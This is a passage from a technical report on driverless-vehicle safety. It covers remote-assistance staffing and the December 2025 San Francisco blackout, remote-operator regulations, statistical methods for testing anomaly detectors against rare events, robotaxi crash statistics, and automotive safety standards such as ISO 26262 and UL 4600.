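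None of the companies told Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help, but Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the time its assistants spend on them. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 trips a week. If each assistant handles one request at a time, they spend at most about 1.8 minutes per trip on requests, and less if they are sometimes idle.

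In a February filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Tesla (2026) stated that all its remote operators are in the United States. Those in Austin support its robotaxi service there, and others in the San Francisco Bay Area serve as backup. Tesla argued that domestic staff know local driving customs better and have more reliable connections, but it gave no measurements and was commenting on a competitor.

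According to Tesla's March 26 letter to Markey, these operators can change the vehicle's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at up to 10 mph. They may take control only at 2 mph or less, according to one passage of the letter, or only from a standstill, according to another.

Waymo rejects remote driving but has a tool that resembles it. If a vehicle has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph with fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

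The table combines the companies' letters with later answers to Markey's office. The delays are only roughly comparable because some companies gave medians and others gave ranges or worst cases.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Delay in one direction | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
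| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

### How many operators a fleet needs

The following example uses invented request rates. Suppose 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each asks for help once an hour, and each request keeps one operator busy for one minute. The average number of busy operators is

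3,000 × 1 minute / 60 minutes = 50

Fifty operators would not be enough, because requests do not arrive evenly. The Erlang C formula, used by call centres, gives the share of requests that have to wait, assuming that they arrive randomly and independently and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. With 55 operators, about 38% of requests have to wait, and those wait 12 seconds on average. With 70 operators, only about one in 200 has to wait, for an average of 3 seconds.

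If something makes every vehicle request help three times an hour, handling the requests would take an average of 150 operators, but only 70 are on duty. At first, about 150 requests arrive each minute and the operators complete 70, so the queue grows by 80 a minute. If each vehicle stands still until it gets an answer, the queue grows until the vehicles still driving send only 70 requests a minute. At that point, 1,400 vehicles are driving, 70 are getting help and 1,530 are waiting, each for about 22 minutes.

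Longer requests increase the number of operators a fleet needs, just as more requests do. If an operator takes three minutes instead of one to understand an unfamiliar situation, the fleet also needs 150 operators.

The calculation also limits how many false alarms are acceptable. In the earlier example with correlated frames, the filtered detector raised about 118 false alarms an hour. If each led to a one-minute request, 3,000 vehicles would keep 5,900 operators busy.

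### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

It is reasonable to assume that requests for help with a carpet in the road are random and independent, but a power cut makes every vehicle in a district send the same request at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. In its filing with the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that the vehicles then wait for an answer. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions and added to the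 congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. This fits the figure from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which counted at least 63 manual retrievals. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

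Most vehicles got through most junctions, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But SFCTA reports that stuck Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. The same surge had overloaded both the assistants and the hotline.

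Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the software and the staffing depended on each other. A rule that made vehicles wait for confirmation was harmless while assistants answered promptly, but when there were too few assistants, the waiting vehicles blocked junctions. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which assistants released them mattered. That order is hard to manage when each vehicle is treated as a separate case.

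Tesla told the commission that its own vehicles completed every ride that day. This is weak evidence about its driverless technology, because all its rides in California had a safety driver in the driver's seat, as Tesla acknowledged in an earlier filing.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that one decision replaces thousands of separate confirmations. This addresses the cause of the queue better than hiring more assistants would, but it removes a check that the company had introduced out of caution. Waymo has not published error rates for crossings with and without confirmation, so it is unclear whether removing the check makes crossings less safe or whether the vehicles' waits in December were unnecessary.

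### The rules for remote staff

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, in its original text, defines a "remote intervention operator". This person may activate or deactivate the ADS, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route, help passengers, and confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also ask the ADS to move the stopped vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator is not allowed to drive, so Tesla's direct control at up to 10 mph would fall outside this role. A manufacturer applying for approval must document the conditions that trigger a request to the operator, which would include the alarm threshold of any detector that triggers one.

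Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, assigns a similar role to a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it presents possible manoeuvres with the data needed to assess them, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. The supervisor can also deactivate the driving function, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must enter that condition by itself.

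The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for organisations to be licensed as operators of vehicles that travel with "no user in charge", meaning that nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, and the Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. A staff shortage like the one in San Francisco would therefore be the operator's failure, not an individual assistant's.

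California's new rules address several of the problems seen in the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published on April 28, announced that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* clarifies that the vehicles do not have to be gone by then. A vehicle stuck in a queue for remote help might be unable to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

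The April rules also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, and define the two roles in line with SAE International's terms. In autumn 2026 California adopted a law that requires remote staff to be based in the United States from July 2028. Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Waymo used remote staff abroad. Markey has announced a federal bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for network delay and for reporting.

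The global rules of 2026 are less precise. According to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal to amend them, the UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal is to define monitoring, assistance and intervention separately, and to state which kinds of remote support the regulation covers. Without these definitions, one manufacturer could use a term for a person who answers questions while another uses it for a person who steers.

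### What remote help can be relied on for

People can recognise an object they have never seen on a road, understand a police officer's gestures, and tell an empty bag from a rock, abilities that the vehicle in front of the carpet lacks. One assistant can serve dozens of vehicles if requests are rare. Motional uses the assistants' answers as training data so that its vehicles need help less often.

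Almost all of the value of remote assistance depends on the vehicle having time to wait. Waymo writes that its requests for assistance are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. In a safety argument, developers should therefore not rely on remote assistants to prevent a collision with a person who steps out from behind a trailer, however fast the network is. They can include the help assistants give a stopped vehicle in deciding whether to drive on, if they have measured how often the assistants' answers are right.

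Those answers may be less reliable than they seem. The assistant sees the scene on a screen, without having seen the preceding minutes, and is under some pressure to be quick, since Waymo and Motional both measure how long their staff take. An assistant who has approved many sensible plans in a row may also approve a bad one. Suppose the fleet of 3,000 vehicles sends 3,000 requests an hour, one proposed plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and assistants catch 90% of the dangerous plans. They would then approve a dangerous plan about every three hours and 20 minutes, leaving only the vehicle's own check to stop it.

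Working conditions affect these error rates and differ widely between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. The companies have not published error rates that would show how much these differences matter. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

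Dependence on the network is harder to remove than a shortage of staff. Waymo can transfer work to another centre if one fails, but this does not help when the mobile network fails in the city where the vehicles drive. Several companies program their vehicles to pull over or stop if they lose the connection. This is a sensible precaution for one vehicle, but if hundreds did it in the same district, they could repeat the San Francisco congestion, and this time no assistant could release them. Before a fleet grows, its operator should therefore test what happens when every vehicle in an area loses its connection at once, and count how many stop outside the traffic lanes.

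## Testing a detector against rare events

Nobody can schedule the anomalies that a detector has to catch, though an operator can rehearse a lost network connection at any time. Developers therefore have to draw conclusions from a few encounters, and often from tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If developers choose n so that this chance is 5% and every trial succeeds, they can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. The number of trials they need is

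n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula to miles of driving. US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred vehicles 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 observed deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

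Aslam and colleagues cite a requirement of similar magnitude, 6.62 billion kilometres, for motorway functions. Their project's sensors produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, so driving that distance would generate about 220 million terabytes of data.

Counting crashes instead of deaths requires far fewer test miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the study, Bishop (2016) read from the study's graph that about one million miles would be enough, because seat belts and airbags will continue to keep most crashes from becoming fatal. This argument is sensible for people inside the vehicle, but seat belts and airbags do not protect pedestrians, who were the victims in both Tempe and San Francisco.

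The European Commission's 2022 regulation counts hours instead of miles. It lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote in the original text gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. By the rule of three, demonstrating this figure takes

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. A hundred vehicles driving around the clock would need 34 years. At 25 mph they would cover 750 million miles, so at that speed the European figure is almost three times as strict as the US average that Kalra and Paddock used. The footnote allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. Any practical approval will have to rely on them, since the software will change many times in 30 million hours. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe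 Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many vehicles are already on the road.

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a detector must encounter 299 independent anomalies and catch them all. If it misses one, the test needs 473 anomalies. Kalra and Paddock note that the automotive industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would require 69 anomalies with no misses. Estimating a miss rate of 1% to within 20% would take about 9,600 anomalies, because the estimate needs about 96 misses.

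These numbers seem manageable compared with 275 million miles, but independent examples are hard to collect. Frames from one video are so alike that each video counts as roughly one test, so a detector that found every object in the 20 videos of Street Obstacle Sequences would show only that its miss rate is below about 14%. That result would also apply only to the mix of objects and conditions in the test.

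### From a miss rate to a risk

A miss rate alone does not say how dangerous a detector's misses are. For one kind of anomaly, the risk per hour is

R = λ · m · h

where λ is the number of encounters per hour, m is the chance that the detector misses the anomaly, and h is the chance that a miss causes the harm in question, here a death. Suppose a vehicle meets solid lost cargo, such as the carpet, once in 1,000 hours. The detector misses 1% of it, and one miss in 1,000 kills someone. The risk is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the European figure.

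Developers know some of these three factors much better than others. In 100,000 hours a fleet would meet about 100 pieces of cargo, enough to estimate λ to within about 20% if the vehicles recorded them all. The 299 trials give an upper limit for m. Estimating h directly with the same precision as λ would take about 96,000 misses, but the detector would miss only about one object in those 100,000 hours. Developers therefore have to derive h from crash data and simulations, and it depends on speed, the object's weight and the traffic behind. If h were actually one in 100, cargo alone would account for the whole European figure. For a kind of anomaly that nobody has thought of, λ is also unknown.

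Multiplying averages can also hide most of the risk. Suppose 5% of the encounters happen at night, when the detector misses 15% of the cargo and one miss in 100 is fatal. By day it misses 0.25%, and one miss in 2,000 is fatal. Averaged over all encounters, the miss rate is still about 1% and the chance that a miss is fatal is about one in 1,000. Yet the risk is nearly eight times the earlier result, because most misses happen at night, when they are more likely to be fatal. Developers should therefore multiply the factors separately for each condition and then add the results. Each condition then needs its own 299 trials, which are much harder to obtain at night.

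### Scenario catalogues and fault injection

Developers can get evidence sooner by skipping the uneventful miles and testing only the situations that matter. The European regulation divides these scenarios into nominal ones (ordinary traffic), critical ones (such as heavy rain or low sun glaring into a camera) and component failures. It sets numerical requirements for some of them. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

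When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β = 6 m/s² is the deceleration, ρ = 0.1 s is the time to initiate braking, and τ = 0.3 s is the time the brakes take to reach full force. These values apply to vehicles whose passengers are all seated and belted. At a difference of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds. The five-frame filter described earlier would take longer than 0.1 seconds, so a vehicle with such a filter would have to start evaluating the other car while that car is still in its own lane. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

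Coverage measures show how much of a catalogue the tests have reached. The strictest measure requires a test of every combination of conditions, such as the 1,728 in Hawkins's stop-sign example. A weaker one requires only that every pair of conditions, such as fog and low light, occur together in at least one test. This takes about 20 tests for the same example, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once. Even a score of 100% on either measure covers only the conditions that the developers listed.

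Past crashes are another source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing a driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because scenarios drawn from such crashes reflect human failures, they include few of the scenes an anomaly detector is meant to catch, which a person handles easily but a network misreads.

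Fault injection tests how a monitor responds to component faults. Engineers freeze a camera image, delete lidar points, or delay or forge a message, then record whether the monitor responds and how soon. They can repeat each fault thousands of times and know exactly when it began. Guerin and colleagues, for example, added smoke, sun flare and lost pixels to a car simulation. Their monitor prevented four of eight accidents across 53 runs, but with so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share prevented is about 16% to 84%. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show what happens with a fault that nobody thought to inject, or whether artificial smoke affects a network in the same way as real smoke.

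### Making rare events common

Importance sampling lets a simulator produce dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road and corrects the result afterwards. Developers draw scenes x₁ to xₙ from a distribution q that favours danger, and weight each failure by the ratio of the scene's real probability p to its probability in the simulator:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose that a person steps out less than 15 metres ahead in one of every 100,000 drives past a parked trailer, and that the simulator includes such a person in half of its runs. Each failure with a person present then gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 to correct for the oversampling. If the vehicle fails in 100 of 2,000 runs, always with a person present, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million drives. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million drives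 for the same precision.

The estimate is weakest for the other 1,000 runs, which represent nearly everything that happens on the road. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the vehicle fails in fewer than 0.3% of ordinary encounters, and 0.3% is 3,000 times the estimated rate. The estimate therefore depends on the developers having guessed correctly where the failures are.

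Developers can automate that guess with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward. They train simulated road users to provoke collisions, but must also penalise implausible behaviour. Otherwise, a simulated car can earn the full reward by ramming the vehicle at the last moment, which teaches developers nothing useful. If they know how probable each action is in real traffic, they can apply the weights above to obtain a failure rate. Without those probabilities, they get a list of failures to repair but can't estimate how often such failures would occur. Because the method works with the cars and pedestrians already in the simulator, it will find planning errors more readily than a network's failure to recognise a carpet.

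Extreme value methods start from near misses in real driving. For each encounter, analysts record the shortest time to collision. They then fit a curve to the most dangerous values and extend it to zero, which is a collision. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(collision) = ζ · (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

In this formula, ζ is the share of encounters in which the time to collision falls below a limit u, σ describes how quickly smaller values become rarer, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. Suppose u is 1.5 seconds, one encounter in 1,000 falls below it, and σ is 0.2 seconds. As ξ approaches 0, the formula gives about one collision in two million encounters. With ξ = 0.1 it gives one in 270,000, and with ξ = −0.1 about one in a billion. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but a small sample of near misses is often not enough to distinguish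 between these values of ξ.

Extrapolating from near misses to collisions assumes that a collision is a near miss that went slightly further. But a vehicle that fails to detect an object, such as a carpet, doesn't brake at all, rather than braking late, so years of well-handled near misses contain no information about this kind of failure.

### Staged objects and silent running

Track tests use real objects, cameras and road conditions, such as a carpet on a wet road. Staff place an object at a measured position and, as the vehicle approaches, record the distance at which the alarm sounds and whether the vehicle stops. Aslam and colleagues staged two scenes in a car park that illustrate this procedure but do not establish a miss rate.

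It is tempting to reach 300 trials by repeating a few objects. Suppose a team uses 30 objects and drives past each ten times. If the results for the same object have a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 37

independent trials. Even without a miss, they would show only that the miss rate is below about 8%. More objects are worth much more than more runs.

Silent running, also called shadow mode, uses ordinary traffic instead. A new detector runs in vehicles already in service and receives their sensor data, but does not affect how they drive. The vehicles save a recording whenever the detector would have raised an alarm, and people judge the recordings. This gives the false alarm rate at the true frequency of anomalies, which no benchmark provides. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would collect 10,000 hours of data daily. If they recorded no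 false alarm in the first 3,000 hours, the developers could claim a rate below one in 1,000 hours.

Misses are much harder to count, because a detector that raises no alarm saves no recording of what it missed. The recordings of collisions and hard braking described earlier reveal some of them. Silent running also can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had responded to the new detector. If the detector would have stopped the vehicle, the rest of the recording only shows what happened without the stop. Developers can replay the scene in a simulator from that moment, but the result then depends on the simulator.

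### When a simulator can be believed

The European regulation makes the credibility of a manufacturer's simulation tools a separate part of the assessment. To check simulated sensor effects, engineers can compare them with real ones at several stages. They first record a real effect under measured conditions, such as the lidar returns from wet plastic at ten distances. They then rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the raw data, such as the number and strength of the returns. Finally, they run the detector on both versions and compare its scores. They should keep some distances and weather conditions out of the tuning, because a simulator tuned to fit ten recordings will match those ten even if it is inaccurate under other conditions.

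Real and simulated results need to be compared scene by scene, because the miss rates can match even when the detector misses different scenes. Suppose a detector misses ten of 100 real scenes and ten of their 100 simulated copies. If it misses both versions of only one scene, the overlap is what chance alone would produce, and the simulated results do not help predict which real scenes the detector will miss.

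The shortage of real recordings that makes a simulator necessary for rare effects also limits the comparison between simulated and real scenes. A team may have 20 real recordings of low sun on a dirty, wet lens. If the detector behaves the same way on all 20 recordings and their simulated copies, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its behavior differs in fewer than 14% of such scenes. A simulated miss rate of 0.1% would therefore be weak evidence of the real rate. Simulations of rare optical effects are more useful for finding failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce with a real camera.

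A simulator cannot generate unknown kinds of anomaly, because developers have to list each kind and assign it a probability before they can sample it. Importance sampling does not help, because a scene that the simulator never produces has a sampling probability of q = 0, and no weight can make up for its absence. Randomly combining shapes and materials widens the catalogue, but someone still has to choose which ones to combine.

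### Estimating what nobody has seen

Although developers cannot list the unknown kinds, they can estimate how often they will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, which originated in code-breaking, uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

share of future encounters that will be of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, and n is the total number of anomalies recorded. Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 anomalies of 120 kinds, 40 of them seen only once. About 2% (40/2,000) of future anomalies will be of a kind the fleet has not recorded. If a vehicle meets an anomaly every 100 hours, it meets a new kind about every 5,000 hours, and a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day meets about two a day.

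A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower limit for the number of kinds not yet seen, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With 40 kinds seen once and 16 seen twice, this limit is 50.

Both estimates depend on what counts as a kind. If one annotator groups sofas and armchairs together and another separates them, f₁ changes even though the objects on the road are the same. The estimates also assume that future driving resembles past driving, so they no longer hold when the fleet moves to a new city. They give frequency but don't indicate harm, so the 2% could be odd garden furniture or people in unfamiliar postures.

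A larger difficulty is that the log may contain only what the detector flagged. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can partly estimate what is missing. Suppose the detector flags 400 anomalies, passengers and other drivers report 100, and 50 appear in both sets. The detector has found half of the independently reported anomalies, so the estimated total is 400 × 100 / 50 = 800. The two sources together recorded 450, which leaves an estimated 350 that both missed. The method assumes that the sources are independent, but a large object in good light is easy for both the detector and people to notice, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is still more useful than assuming the log is complete.

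### What robotaxi crash statistics measure

The largest published record of driverless operation comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
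| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The comparison group is passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its vehicles drive most and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It pools all software releases. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their number assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

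An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, also found an advantage for Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, explains that the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods, but the size of the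 advantage clearly depends on which crashes are counted. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which used vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 as a second comparison group. Waymo's vehicles still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than this group. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo, and the study was still in peer review. Its results weaken the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers.

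There is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers in these cities, but it applies to the whole vehicle, including its sensors, cautious speed, maps and remote assistants. The fleet had about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. If missed anomalies caused two of them, a detector twice as bad would have raised the total to 182. That increase would not be visible in the statistics, because chance alone could easily move the total by 25 in either direction.

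False alarms are equally hard to find in these figures. A needless stop counts only if someone is hurt, an airbag deploys or another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of the remaining crashes. Unexpected braking or inattentive drivers behind could explain some of them, but the published categories do not separate the two causes.

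Some failures to interpret an unusual scene do not appear in counts of injury crashes. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the state suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service after its vehicles repeatedly entered restricted areas, including a construction zone in November 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the recall filing, which lists 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if Waymo's comparison had included freeways.

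A second recall, also described by AutoSpies, concerns a crash in May 2026. A robotaxi stopped at a police officer's hand signal, but when crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer, it drove on into another vehicle. The software had recognised the unusual situation but did not retain that information. This could appear in the crash statistics at most as one more collision at an intersection. To judge the detector, outsiders would need to know how often the vehicles met unusual scenes, how often an alarm followed and what the vehicle did next. The crash figures from Waymo and IIHS include none of this information.

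## Safety standards and the safety case

Developers combine tests, analyses and design decisions in a safety case to argue that a detector is good enough, because neither crash statistics nor any single test can prove it. Five engineering standards guide this work, and they cover different ways a detector can fail.

### What each standard contributes

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a memory error that freezes the anomaly score at zero, but not a low score that a working detector gives to a carpet on the road. Engineers identify the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (S1 to S3, from light to fatal injuries), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (C1 to C3, how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL),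 a grade from A to D for how rigorous development must be. The standard sets out the grades in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management (QM).

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the detector gives an anomaly a low score. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which expose an insufficiency in the software and lead to dangerous behaviour. One example is wet plastic film that reflects light like a road surface. Engineers reduce the risk from the conditions they find, then test for others until the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria. The standard does not assign Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), and engineers set the acceptance criteria themselves.

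ISO/PAS 8800, whose rules on data appear above, extends both standards to AI. It leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards and focuses on the argument that the AI components are safe. One annex gives an example structure for this argument, and another covers the gaps in ISO 26262 when it is applied to machine learning. Developers also have to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the vehicles are in service.

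ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of a whole Level 3 or Level 4 system, from design to the period after deployment. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025. ISO marked it for revision that December.

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, but it does not set a maximum miss rate.

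All five standards are voluntary, although a law or a customer's contract can require them. ISO publishes standards but issues no certificates, so an "ISO-certified" detector is one that another organisation has assessed. The standard determines what that assessment can establish.

| Standard | What an assessor can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The detector's hardware and software went through the process that its ASIL requires | Whether it recognises a carpet |
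| ISO 21448 | The developers searched for triggering conditions and met their own acceptance criteria | Whether the criteria are strict enough, and which conditions they overlooked |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data, training and tests followed a safety life cycle, and an argument links them to the requirements | How well a detector has to perform, since the specification sets no level |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The vehicle's safety concept follows the guidance and gives the detector a defined role | Whether the detector can fulfil that role |
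| UL 4600 | The safety case covers the required topics and withstood an independent assessment | Whether its assumptions hold on the road |

A supplier can hold a certificate for its development process without having one for the detector. ISO explains that some requirements of ISO 26262 address this process and serve to demonstrate an organisation's capability. A buyer needs to know which software version the assessor examined, for which ASIL, and on what assumptions about the rest of the vehicle.

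### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

The 2024 document is a publicly available specification, a type that ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO decided to revise it. ISO abandoned an earlier plan to produce another specification of the same type, in parts. The proposal for general requirements, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, ended on March 16.

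On October 7, 2026, ISO registered two new projects, both intended as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI method and leave machine learning to later parts, so a developer of a learned detector may have to wait for one of those parts to get more specific requirements. Because registration is an early stage, the 2024 edition remains the one to use. In June 2026, ISO also began work on a technical report that applies the specification to automotive use cases.

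ISO is also revising the software part of ISO 26262. A draft third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* is with ISO's member bodies for comment and will replace the 2018 edition.

### One hazard, from analysis to evidence

Suppose a driverless robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h towards an unknown object in its lane. The hazard is that it does not brake. The severity is S3 because the object could be a person lying on the road, although hitting a roll of carpet might cause only light injuries. Controllability is C3 because nobody in the vehicle can intervene.

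The exposure rating depends on how the engineers describe the situation. If the vehicle encounters solid lost cargo once in 1,000 hours, as assumed earlier, and drives 5,000 hours a year, it encounters about five pieces a year. That corresponds to E2, and the sum of 8 gives ASIL B. If the situation is "anything in the lane ahead", including cars and pedestrians, it arises on almost every trip, which corresponds to E4 and gives ASIL D. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops. Since the same braking function has to respond to both cargo and pedestrians, ASIL D is the better choice.

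The safety goal could then read: "The vehicle shall not collide at a harmful speed with an object in its lane." ASIL D applies to faults that violate this goal. For insufficiencies, the developers need an acceptance criterion. Suppose they allow lost cargo a tenth of the European Commission's indicative figure, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. With one encounter in 1,000 hours and one death in 1,000 failures to respond, the permissible share of failures x follows from

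0.001 × x × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸, so x = 1%

Hawkins derives the stop-sign requirement similarly. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle will probably encounter over that distance gives the permissible chance of missing each one. The frame rate and the decision software then determine how many frames the network must detect the sign in.

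The next step is allocation. Suppose the ordinary driving function responds to 90% of unknown objects by itself, for example because lidar registers something solid. The detector then has to catch 90% of the rest. Hodge and colleagues insist on measurable requirements, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a call for "a robust OOD detector". For this vehicle, they could be:

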